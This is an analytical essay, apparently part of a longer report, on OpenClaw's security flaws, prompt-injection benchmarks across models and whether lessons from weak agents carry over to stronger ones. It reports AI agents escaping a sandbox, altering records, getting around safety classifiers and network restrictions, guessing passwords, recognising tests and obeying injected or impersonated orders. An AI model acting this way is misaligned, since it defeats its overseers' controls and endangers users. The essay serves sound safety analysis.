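There is some evidence of what OpenClaw's operators did after it fixed three serious flaws on January 29. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that most of the exposed instances SecurityScorecard then found were running older versions, and that 12,812 instances would let an attacker run code on the machine. HealSecurity's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives a larger SecurityScorecard count of 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 internet addresses. The 35.4% in SecurityScorecard's own post seems to come from these figures. SecurityScorecard noted that exposure to a flaw normally peaks at the first scan and then falls as people apply patches. Here it rose, because new operators were arriving faster than existing ones secured their agents.

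*ASTELD* (2026) reports that by late March about 500,000 instances were internet-facing and more than 15,000 of them were exploitable through known flaws. The vulnerable share had apparently fallen from about a third to 3%, while the number of vulnerable instances had hardly changed. This could happen if newcomers installed a patched version and a group of early operators never upgraded. I would not put much weight on the comparison, though, because the scans used different methods and *ASTELD* gives the same figure for all running instances as for those reachable from the internet, which can't be right unless almost nobody keeps an agent private. In May, Cyera found about 65,000 public instances with one search engine and 180,000 with another.

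### What the repairs changed

Most of OpenClaw's patches fixed one flaw without changing the design that had produced it. *X.js* (2026) examines flaws in which untrusted text reaches a sensitive operation, such as a shell command, without an adequate check. Of OpenClaw's 56 advisories of this kind, 50 repeated a class of flaw that the project had already patched elsewhere in its code. The count includes only cases where the earlier patch blocked the original attack. Excluding OpenClaw, 34% of the year's advisories were repeats, so the project is an extreme case of a common problem. Closer scrutiny could also explain some of the repetition, because people who find one flaw tend to look for similar ones nearby.

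Suwansathit and colleagues blame OpenClaw's architecture, in which each part decides whom to trust at each place in the code where the question arises, with no common check across them. Over three days in February, the developers separately fixed three ways to bypass the list of permitted commands. All three existed because OpenClaw judged a command by its text, which can differ from what the operating system does with it. Another fix, to the sandbox, added 691 lines of code and removed six. OpenClaw had been passing the operator's sandbox settings to other software without checking whether they were safe.

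One repair depends on both the scaffold and the model. OpenClaw lets one agent send a request to another, and it used to store that request as though the user had typed it. A patch now records where the message came from and adds a short label for the model to read. The scaffold always adds the label, but the model still has to take it into account.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context the model reads, and two concern the connection to the model provider. The repairs that Suwansathit and colleagues, Oasis and Cyera describe all change OpenClaw's code or the advice to its users, and none changes a model. This is mostly appropriate, because a better model wouldn't fix a weak password check. But it means the best-organised repair process in public experimentation handles ordinary software flaws. Someone who finds a hole in OpenClaw can file an advisory and later see which version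 fixed it. There is no widely used equivalent for a model's bad judgement, such as the decision to cancel a stranger's gym booking.

| Where the repair went | After OpenClaw's public failures | After OpenAI's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Patches for individual flaws, scans of uploaded skills, labels on messages between agents | A monitor for whole sessions, better tools for inspecting them |
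| Model | None in the accounts above | Training to remember instructions during long runs |
| Advice to users | Upgrade, replace passwords and keys, reduce the agent's access | None described |

The advice in the middle column can be demanding. Cyera told organisations to assume that an attacker might already have every password or key OpenClaw could access, and to replace them all within 24 hours. A company with a security department might manage that, but someone running an agent on an old laptop at home would probably just install the update.

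Yue's lost instruction is the public failure closest to the one OpenAI repaired. Training a model to remember instructions wouldn't have helped it follow a rule that compaction had already removed from its context, although it might teach the model to keep such rules in its summaries.

The security company Trail of Bits eventually inspected OpenClaw more thoroughly and confirmed 24 flaws, two of them of high severity, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a digest of OpenClaw's own report. The developers shipped the repairs in two releases. One recurring problem was that permissions didn't carry over correctly when one request led to several others. The audit also showed that a long-running agent's permissions need to be rechecked while it works, so that withdrawing its access also affects the job it is already doing.

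Defaults have been slower to change. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, includes a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which draws on an article in The Register. The release also lets several people share a session with one agent, an arrangement OpenClaw's developers had warned was risky.

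### A stronger model in an old scaffold

Suppose an operator set up her OpenClaw agent in February with a fairly weak model. Over the following months she connected her email and calendar, installed a dozen skills and told OpenClaw to always allow certain commands. In October she changes one setting and the agent runs on a much stronger model. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw's design allows this without any change to the rest of the software. The agent keeps its email access, skills, schedule and saved approvals. *ASTELD* counts more than 350 models in use with OpenClaw, and OpenClaw can switch automatically to a backup when the first choice fails.

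A staged release would raise an agent's capability while its permissions were still narrow, then widen those permissions while someone monitored it. Here the agent's capability jumps when its permissions are already at their widest. This violates Trager's condition that each step should differ only slightly from the last, however carefully the developer released the model.

The operator's good experience with the old model is also limited evidence that the new one is safe. After 3,000 runs without an accident, she could be 95% confident that the old agent failed in fewer than one run in 1,000, but the new combination has no runs yet. Some of what she learned still applies, such as that the calendar connection works. But a limit may have held only because the old model never tried to get past it. In OpenAI's trial, earlier models stopped when they met the same kind of restriction, while the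 new one found a way through in an hour. An OpenClaw operator who hasn't installed the patches has also left publicly known security holes open.

Replacing the model can also make an agent safer. In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate of attacks varied by a factor of 17 between models, so an operator who moves from the worst to the best gains a good deal of protection against such attacks. A stronger model may also understand a vague request better. Advice never to change the model would therefore be wrong, but the operator gets the improvements and the new dangers at the same time, with nobody watching.

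The provider has normally tested the new model and may have released it in stages, but can't test it with every scaffold, skill and set of permissions that operators have put together.

She could create her own stage by requiring approval for every command after the change, running a few familiar jobs on copies of her files, and restoring the permissions one at a time. A scaffold could automate part of this by tying each saved approval to the model that was running when the operator gave it. Operators would find this irritating, particularly when a backup model took over during the night and had to wait until morning for permission. I think a scaffold author should accept that irritation for shell commands, but perhaps not for reading a calendar.

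This complicates the overhang argument. The more ready-made scaffolds there are, the sooner a much stronger model gets broad permissions in thousands of homes. By producing these scaffolds, public experimentation may reduce the jump caused by a new scaffold, but it may also remove the delay that would otherwise follow a new model.

### Did the public warnings change the laboratories?

People outside the laboratories recognised the warning at the beginning of February 2026, which left the laboratories about five months to respond before the incidents of July. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that Moltbook was "worth the attention as a warning, not a celebration", and asked what would happen once such agents managed company infrastructure or financial transactions.

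Convincing evidence that laboratories used the time would be a document from those months in which one of them named one of the public failures and changed an evaluation, a release rule or an internal control because of it. OpenAI's account of its trial explains why the company began testing for agents that forget instructions and work around limits, so it would be a natural place to mention such an influence. It mentions neither OpenClaw nor any other outside incident. OpenAI calls the failures "novel" and attributes the new evaluations to its own staff's experience.

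That is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect. The post covers one trial at one company, so it doesn't show what Anthropic, Google and the others did. Companies also rarely list everything that influenced them, and plenty of OpenAI's researchers must have read about Yue's inbox. But the post doesn't support the claim that laboratories learned something from public experiments in time, and people who make that claim should be able to point to a test or rule that changed.

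OpenAI had close contact with OpenClaw, having hired Steinberger and promised to support the project's new foundation. In June it began working on the security of open-source software more generally, through a programme called Patch the Planet. In its first week, engineers using OpenAI's models proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The later audit of OpenClaw was part of this programme. OpenAI says security engineers check each finding before it reaches a project's maintainers, which is the help OpenClaw's overloaded volunteers needed.

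Some laboratory resources therefore went into repairing a public scaffold, through a programme that started before the July incidents. It is unclear whether OpenClaw prompted the programme. Trail of Bits gives the general reason that AI models now produce more reports of flaws than maintainers can sort through. The programme also repairs other people's software, whereas OpenAI's failures that summer came from how it contained and monitored its own agents.

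Standards could in principle carry a lesson to every laboratory at once. NIST, the US standards agency, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began the project on agent identity in 2026. Both deal with problems that OpenClaw drew attention to, but companies were also deploying agents, and either effort would have made sense without OpenClaw. Their subject and timing are not enough to show that the public failures led to them.

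The warnings may have had little effect because the laboratories already knew most of what they contained, as Anthropic's February warning about overly agentic behaviour suggests. The laboratories may also have had too little information to work with. OpenAI built its new evaluations from sessions on its own systems, where it could see what the model had read, written and attempted, and could replay the situation afterwards. An engineer at another company studying the accident with Yue's inbox would have had only her description and some press coverage.

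## Whether lessons from weak agents hold for stronger ones

Even if every laboratory had received Yue's full transcript in February 2026, it would have described only one agent running on one model. Fixing a scaffold helps any model that later runs in it, but a finding about a model's behaviour is useful only if later models behave similarly. Some failures fade as models improve, others persist, and a few appear only once a model is capable enough.

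In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues call a failure contingent if better engineering would probably remove it, and fundamental if fixing it may require a different design. Some failures are both. For example, an agent named Ash announced that it would "reply silently via email only" and then posted the reply on a public Discord channel. Developers could give agents a private place to work, but an agent that doesn't keep track of who can read what might still publish its private notes.

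A contingent failure can last for years if nobody does the engineering to fix it, and training can make a fundamental failure rare without eliminating it. Only results from later models show which failures fade.

### Loops and lost instructions

Loops were among the most ridiculous failures in *Agents of Chaos*. The agent Ash said "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. One agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code so the two could compare.

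Agents that do this can't work alone for long, but by September 2026 some agents could. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer at Clio who left the model running overnight on a task across six code repositories. It stayed on the task for more than 18 hours, and its work needed little rework. In another test, it audited and fixed a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, a job that took Opus 5 more than 20. These are early testers' accounts of a new product, and testers whose agents got stuck are less likely to appear in the coverage, but AutoGPT could not have done work like this.

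The evidence on lost or ignored instructions is more mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports much less reckless behaviour than in earlier models, but Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the new model as much less likely to act outside the boundaries it was given.

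Longer jobs may explain part of this. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing a rule in each hour of work, it loses the rule in 1% of one-hour jobs and about 17% of 18-hour jobs. The hourly rate would have to fall about 18-fold to bring the risk in an 18-hour job down to 1%. Because operators give better agents longer jobs, they can see a failure in the same share of jobs as before even when its hourly rate has fallen.

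### Prompt injection in successive models

A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, and nothing in its design reliably separates them. Shapira and colleagues therefore call prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". The security technologist Bruce Schneier also thinks that preventing it is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier on Security, 2026). A reader objected that the proof Schneier relied on concerns jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the model directly, and that a model with a different architecture might keep instructions and data apart. That is a fair objection to the word "impossible", but the models people run today do not reliably separate the two.

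In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model on an older Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. Anthropic has since retired a Gray Swan benchmark of that generation because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

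The July system card compares four 2026 models on harder tests. A new Gray Swan benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on several models. For coding and computer use, an automated attacker that learns from its failures made 200 attempts at each scenario. For web browsing, Anthropic used 129 environments with attacks by professional testers, who got ten attempts at each. The table gives the results with extended reasoning and no added safeguards.

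| Model | Benchmark: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Coding: successful attempts | Computer use: successful attempts | Browser: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

The attack success rate in coding fell by a factor of more than 12 between Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July. That is a large improvement on a failure that Shapira and colleagues consider fundamental. But the automated attacker still eventually succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. On the benchmark, a single attack worked 0.2% of the time, so if 100,000 agents each read one such attack, about 200 would obey it.

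Greater capability doesn't account for the improvement. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet browser attacks succeeded against it about 30 times as often. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts on the benchmark, against 20.8% for its predecessor. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their competition that a model's family and training method mattered more than its raw capability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) supports this conclusion. It reports that the budget model, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, though it did worse than them on a Gray Swan benchmark.

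A low attack success rate can also be misleading. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 8.4%, but its success at the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, largely because a spending limit cut its runs short.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that had beaten vulnerable models rarely worked on stronger ones. A collection of every successful injection against hobbyists' cheap agents would therefore be of little help in predicting which attacks will beat next year's best model. The general warning that agents that read email are exposed to injection has held up much better.

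### Whose orders count

Shapira and colleagues found that agents, whether running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. OpenClaw's prompt identifies the model's owner, but the model cannot verify that a message comes from her.

Part of this depends on the scaffold, which could check the sender's account instead of the display name and withhold the tools from anyone but the owner. That would have stopped the researcher who impersonated Ash's owner. It wouldn't help when the owner asks the agent to deal with an email that contains someone else's orders. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues expect the confusion to persist even with authentication, but they tested only two models, so their case is mostly theoretical.

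Shapira and colleagues also describe a mismatch between what agents may do and what they understand. On Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, a level 2 agent can carry out defined sub-tasks, while a level 3 agent also recognises when a task is beyond its abilities and hands control to a human. The paper puts OpenClaw agents at level 2 in understanding, though they take actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and rewriting their own configuration. It warns that engineering that adds capability without fixing this mismatch "may widen rather than close the safety gap".

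### Failures that need a capable agent

An agent can't behave differently under test unless it recognises the test. As a test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, two agents running on Opus 4.6, and claimed to be their real owner. Doug replied, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." Mira listed a test by the laboratory as one of three possible explanations.

When models can recognise tests, evaluations become less trustworthy, because they may measure only how a model behaves when it suspects somebody is watching. Anthropic reports that its recent models voiced such suspicions more and more often until Opus 5, which voiced them less often for reasons the company doesn't understand. But when Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity, it also found cases in which the model took account of a grader without writing about it, so the fall in written suspicions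 may not mean that the model recognises fewer tests.

Public use can expose a model that behaves well only under test, provided that someone notices the misbehavior. An operator who asks her agent to sort her email isn't running a test, so such a model would misbehave while doing the task.

Failures are harder to notice when a model conceals them. Anthropic used automated summaries to inspect more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts. It found a surprising number in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. Opus 5 was much better than earlier models at admitting bad or lazy work, though. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and caught it trying to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after someone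 accidentally logged it out of a service.

Weak agents are bad at concealment, so even many visible failures among them are poor evidence about what a strong agent would hide. The most informative models are those that try to hide something and do it clumsily. Anthropic's monitoring suggests that some frontier models are at this stage, as does the discovery that OpenAI's agents had altered records in July. But the monitoring record would look much the same if other attempts had gone undetected, so it can't show how long this stage will last.

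Agents can also fail together. When Doug and Mira compared notes on the email from their supposed owner, their agreement made them more confident in the same flawed check. Ash shared the link to its tampered rules with another agent without being asked. Ash ran on the less expensive Kimi K2.5, so bad instructions can probably spread without much capability. Sustained joint work, such as when agents discussed their hardest tasks during OpenAI's July tests, seems to need more capability. No study here ran weaker models in the same setting to test this.

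Labs know less about groups of agents than about single ones. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of its alignment assessment of Opus 5. According to the review, the assessment barely covered settings with several agents, and Opus 5 could pass on claims from agents working under it without checking them. Hobbyists who run several agents together could find such failures first.

### Wentworth's objection

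John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, accepts that most engineering succeeds by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that if this works for AI alignment, people will probably survive. He concludes that AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where trial and error fails, so safety research should concentrate on those worlds. Two well-known ways it can fail are a sudden jump in capability and a model that behaves well in order to deceive. Wentworth adds several that don't require a highly intelligent adversary.

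In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the executive no longer sees the problems, but customers have as many as before. Wentworth thinks training a model on human approval works the same way, fixing some problems and teaching the model to produce others in a form that people don't notice.

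Suppose a hypothetical model has 50 visible failure modes and 50 hidden ones. Training fixes 30 of the visible ones, makes 15 hard to see and leaves 5 unchanged. The number of visible failure modes falls by 90%, from 50 to 5, but the total falls by only 30%, from 100 to 70. A developer who watches public reports would think the work was nearly done.

Another of Wentworth's examples is someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether it could become a bomb. A laboratory test couldn't have revealed the damage from leaded petrol, which took decades of large-scale use to appear. Wentworth also quotes Christiano's point that trial and error favours goals people can measure. Applied to an email agent, this means an operator can easily see whether her inbox is empty, but not whether the replies slowly made her friends think less of her.

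Public experimentation helps find some of these failures, but it is little help with those that training has made invisible. A large and varied crowd asks questions that a developer's testers didn't think of. Long use on a large scale is the only way to find a problem like leaded petrol, though by then it would already have harmed many people.

Wentworth also assumes that people will use trial and error wherever it can work. But often nobody learned from the failures described in earlier sections, because the operator kept no transcript or the report never reached an engineer. Such neglect could lead to catastrophe even in a world whose problems were visible and fixable. If so, better records from public experiments would be valuable in the worlds Wentworth regards as fairly safe.

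Developers who must succeed at the first critical attempt can still learn from earlier ones. A team with one chance to land a spacecraft learns from parts that break on the ground, but it is hard to know which ground tests resemble the landing. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether careful iteration could turn a moderately powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations into one that accepts it everywhere. The paper is a cautious reply that describes itself as "somewhat rambling and unsatisfying" and still expects an attempt to build a superintelligence this way to fail.

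### Ruthenis's objection

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that the evidence concerns the wrong kind of system. The classic fears about AI concern agents that model the world and plan toward goals as humans do, but with more computing power and different values. Ruthenis thought language models were not such agents, so evidence that they don't plot against people would show only that they lack the abilities plotting requires. He concluded that language models were basically safe at any size, apart from misuse, but would never make great scientific discoveries. In his view, removing the limit on their abilities would also remove the limit on how dangerous they were.

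One commenter replied that a powerful agent might do all its serious planning in written language that people could read. He thought this about 15% likely for AI that could automate research, and another commenter thought it much more likely. A third agreed that readable reasoning would be very valuable but saw no sign that developers were on course to keep it reliable. The first commenter also thought careful experiments on current models could produce significant data. Ruthenis admitted he may have chosen his title for effect, but mostly stood by it.

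One part of his forecast has held up poorly. OpenAI's long-running model disproved a mathematical conjecture and escaped its sandbox. Either such models now belong to the class he feared, and studying them is studying the real danger, or systems outside that class can do far more than he expected.

His defenders could answer that reinforcement learning was the kind of change he had warned about. He imagined a developer who correctly decides that current models are safe, then changes the design and still thinks of the system as "just an LLM with some scaffolding and a tiny tweak". On this reading, the reassuring evidence from 2023 stopped applying when the training changed, though nobody announced that it had. This seems the most useful part of his argument. Before relying on an old finding about model behaviour, an engineer should ask what has changed in training since then.

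### How much depends on the model

Neither objection has much force against an exposed control panel, which is dangerous whatever happens inside the model. In safety engineering, accidents can come from the way parts interact even when no part has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods built on this idea to an imaginary AI laboratory based on public documents. One hazard it identifies is a mismatch between the safeguards and the abilities of the model in use. An operator who puts a stronger model into an old OpenClaw set-up creates the same hazard.

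They also found that the published rules named someone who could widen a model's deployment but no one who could narrow it. Such gaps may reflect what companies disclose rather than what they do. But such a gap, or a monitor that takes 30 minutes to respond to a fast agent, would matter with almost any model.

The reply is weaker for failures in which the model makes the decision. Three groups ran OpenClaw with different models and reached different conclusions about how much the model matters.

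| Study | Models in OpenClaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4-Maverick | Prompt injection compromised 37%, 31% and 35% of runs |
| *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 | Set-ups blocked between 17% (DeepSeek) and 83% (Claude) of attacks |
| *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) | GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 | Attacks succeeded more often in more categories with Kimi K2.5, over 205 cases |

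The first result suggests that the scaffold matters most, and the second that the model does. They used different attacks and mostly different models, so neither settles the matter. It is safer to treat harm as the chance that the agent goes wrong multiplied by the damage it can do when it does. Permissions limit that damage, so lessons about them still apply to stronger agents.

A stronger model can fail less often but do more damage when it fails. Suppose an old agent fails in 1% of jobs and does $50 of damage each time. A new one with the same permissions fails in 0.1% of jobs but does $1,000 of damage each time. The expected loss per job rises from $0.50 to $1.

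### Warnings that mislead

An operator who has restored a few deleted files from a backup may conclude that agents' mistakes are easy to fix. As with Ruthenis's developer, though on a smaller scale, the conclusion was reasonable for the old agent, but nobody revisits it for the new one.

Good news can produce the same complacency. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The agents had Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both what the model reads and what it tries to do. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. The safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products, so someone running Opus 5 in OpenClaw may not have them. Even with the safeguards, 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a weakness in about 2% of similar ones. Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks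 can give a false sense of security.

Comparing companies is also hard. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks against its connectors to other services. Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. Readers could easily take a missing score to mean that there is no problem.

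The opposite mistake is to judge every agent by a clumsy one. Ruthenis, for example, expected general intelligence to come from new architectures before language models with scaffolds could achieve it, and gave AutoGPT's repeated failures as one reason. He called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be astonished to be wrong. If a specialist could read AutoGPT that way, a newspaper reader could easily do the same with an agent that sends 500 text messages. Agents also differ greatly at any one time. In a test of multi-stage cyber operations with safeguards off, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of challenges and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%, so someone who had seen only the cheaper Haiku fail would badly underestimate Opus.

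### Whether small incidents change anything

Laboratories have made at least one visible change. Anthropic says it broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. This is better evidence of learning than anything in OpenAI's account of its long-running model. But the impossible tasks seem to reflect what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents behaved worst on tasks they perhaps couldn't do. The real incidents could also be the laboratories' own as easily as public ones, such as a hobbyist losing an inbox.

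The timing of Anthropic's public statements suggests the same thing. The company called for the industry to pace frontier model development in September, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and not in February, when OpenClaw's accidents were in the news. Other things happened between February and September, including the release of much stronger models, so timing alone can't show which event led to the call.

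NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, a few weeks after OpenClaw became popular. A government programme probably takes longer than that to prepare, so the accidents can at most have added urgency. Most small accidents would also fall below the thresholds of the California and New York laws, no matter how many occurred.

Press coverage is poor evidence of public opinion. Measuring how an accident changes opinion would require asking comparable groups of people the same questions about agents before and after a widely reported accident, and separating those who had heard of it from those who hadn't. Moltbook would be a good case, because people who followed the story first heard that agents were plotting and then that humans had probably written much of it. This could have made them more worried, less worried, or less inclined to believe the next report.

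### Whether public agents are still weak

In 2023, the case for early experiments depended on agents that could barely finish a task. By February 2026, volunteers and researchers were running OpenClaw on Claude Opus 4.6, which had been out for a few weeks at most. Anthropic made Opus 5.5 available to outside developers the day it announced the model. Hobbyists can now run agents at home using models close to the best available to the public.

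Today's models will always look weak beside later ones, so that comparison can't show when public experiments should stop. That depends on whether an agent could do serious harm with the access people give it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 probably could, since it completes two-thirds of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges. In the public version, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Such restrictions matter because the model refused malicious requests less often than any other Anthropic tested as an agent, according to its *System Card* (2026).

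The public therefore relies less on models being too incompetent to do harm and more on restrictions that providers can impose. Those restrictions don't cover an open model running on someone's own computer, and a filter that blocks hacking might not stop an agent that cancels a stranger's gym booking while trying to help.

Operators can still choose a weaker model on purpose. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was slightly less aligned on some measures when it handed certain requests to Opus 4.8, but judged the combination safer because Opus 4.8 was less capable. Someone who wants an agent to sort her email could likewise choose Haiku 5.5, which resists many prompt injections about as well as the strongest models and is far worse at hacking. It would also be somewhat worse at difficult jobs, and the people most eager to experiment with agents are probably the least willing to accept that.
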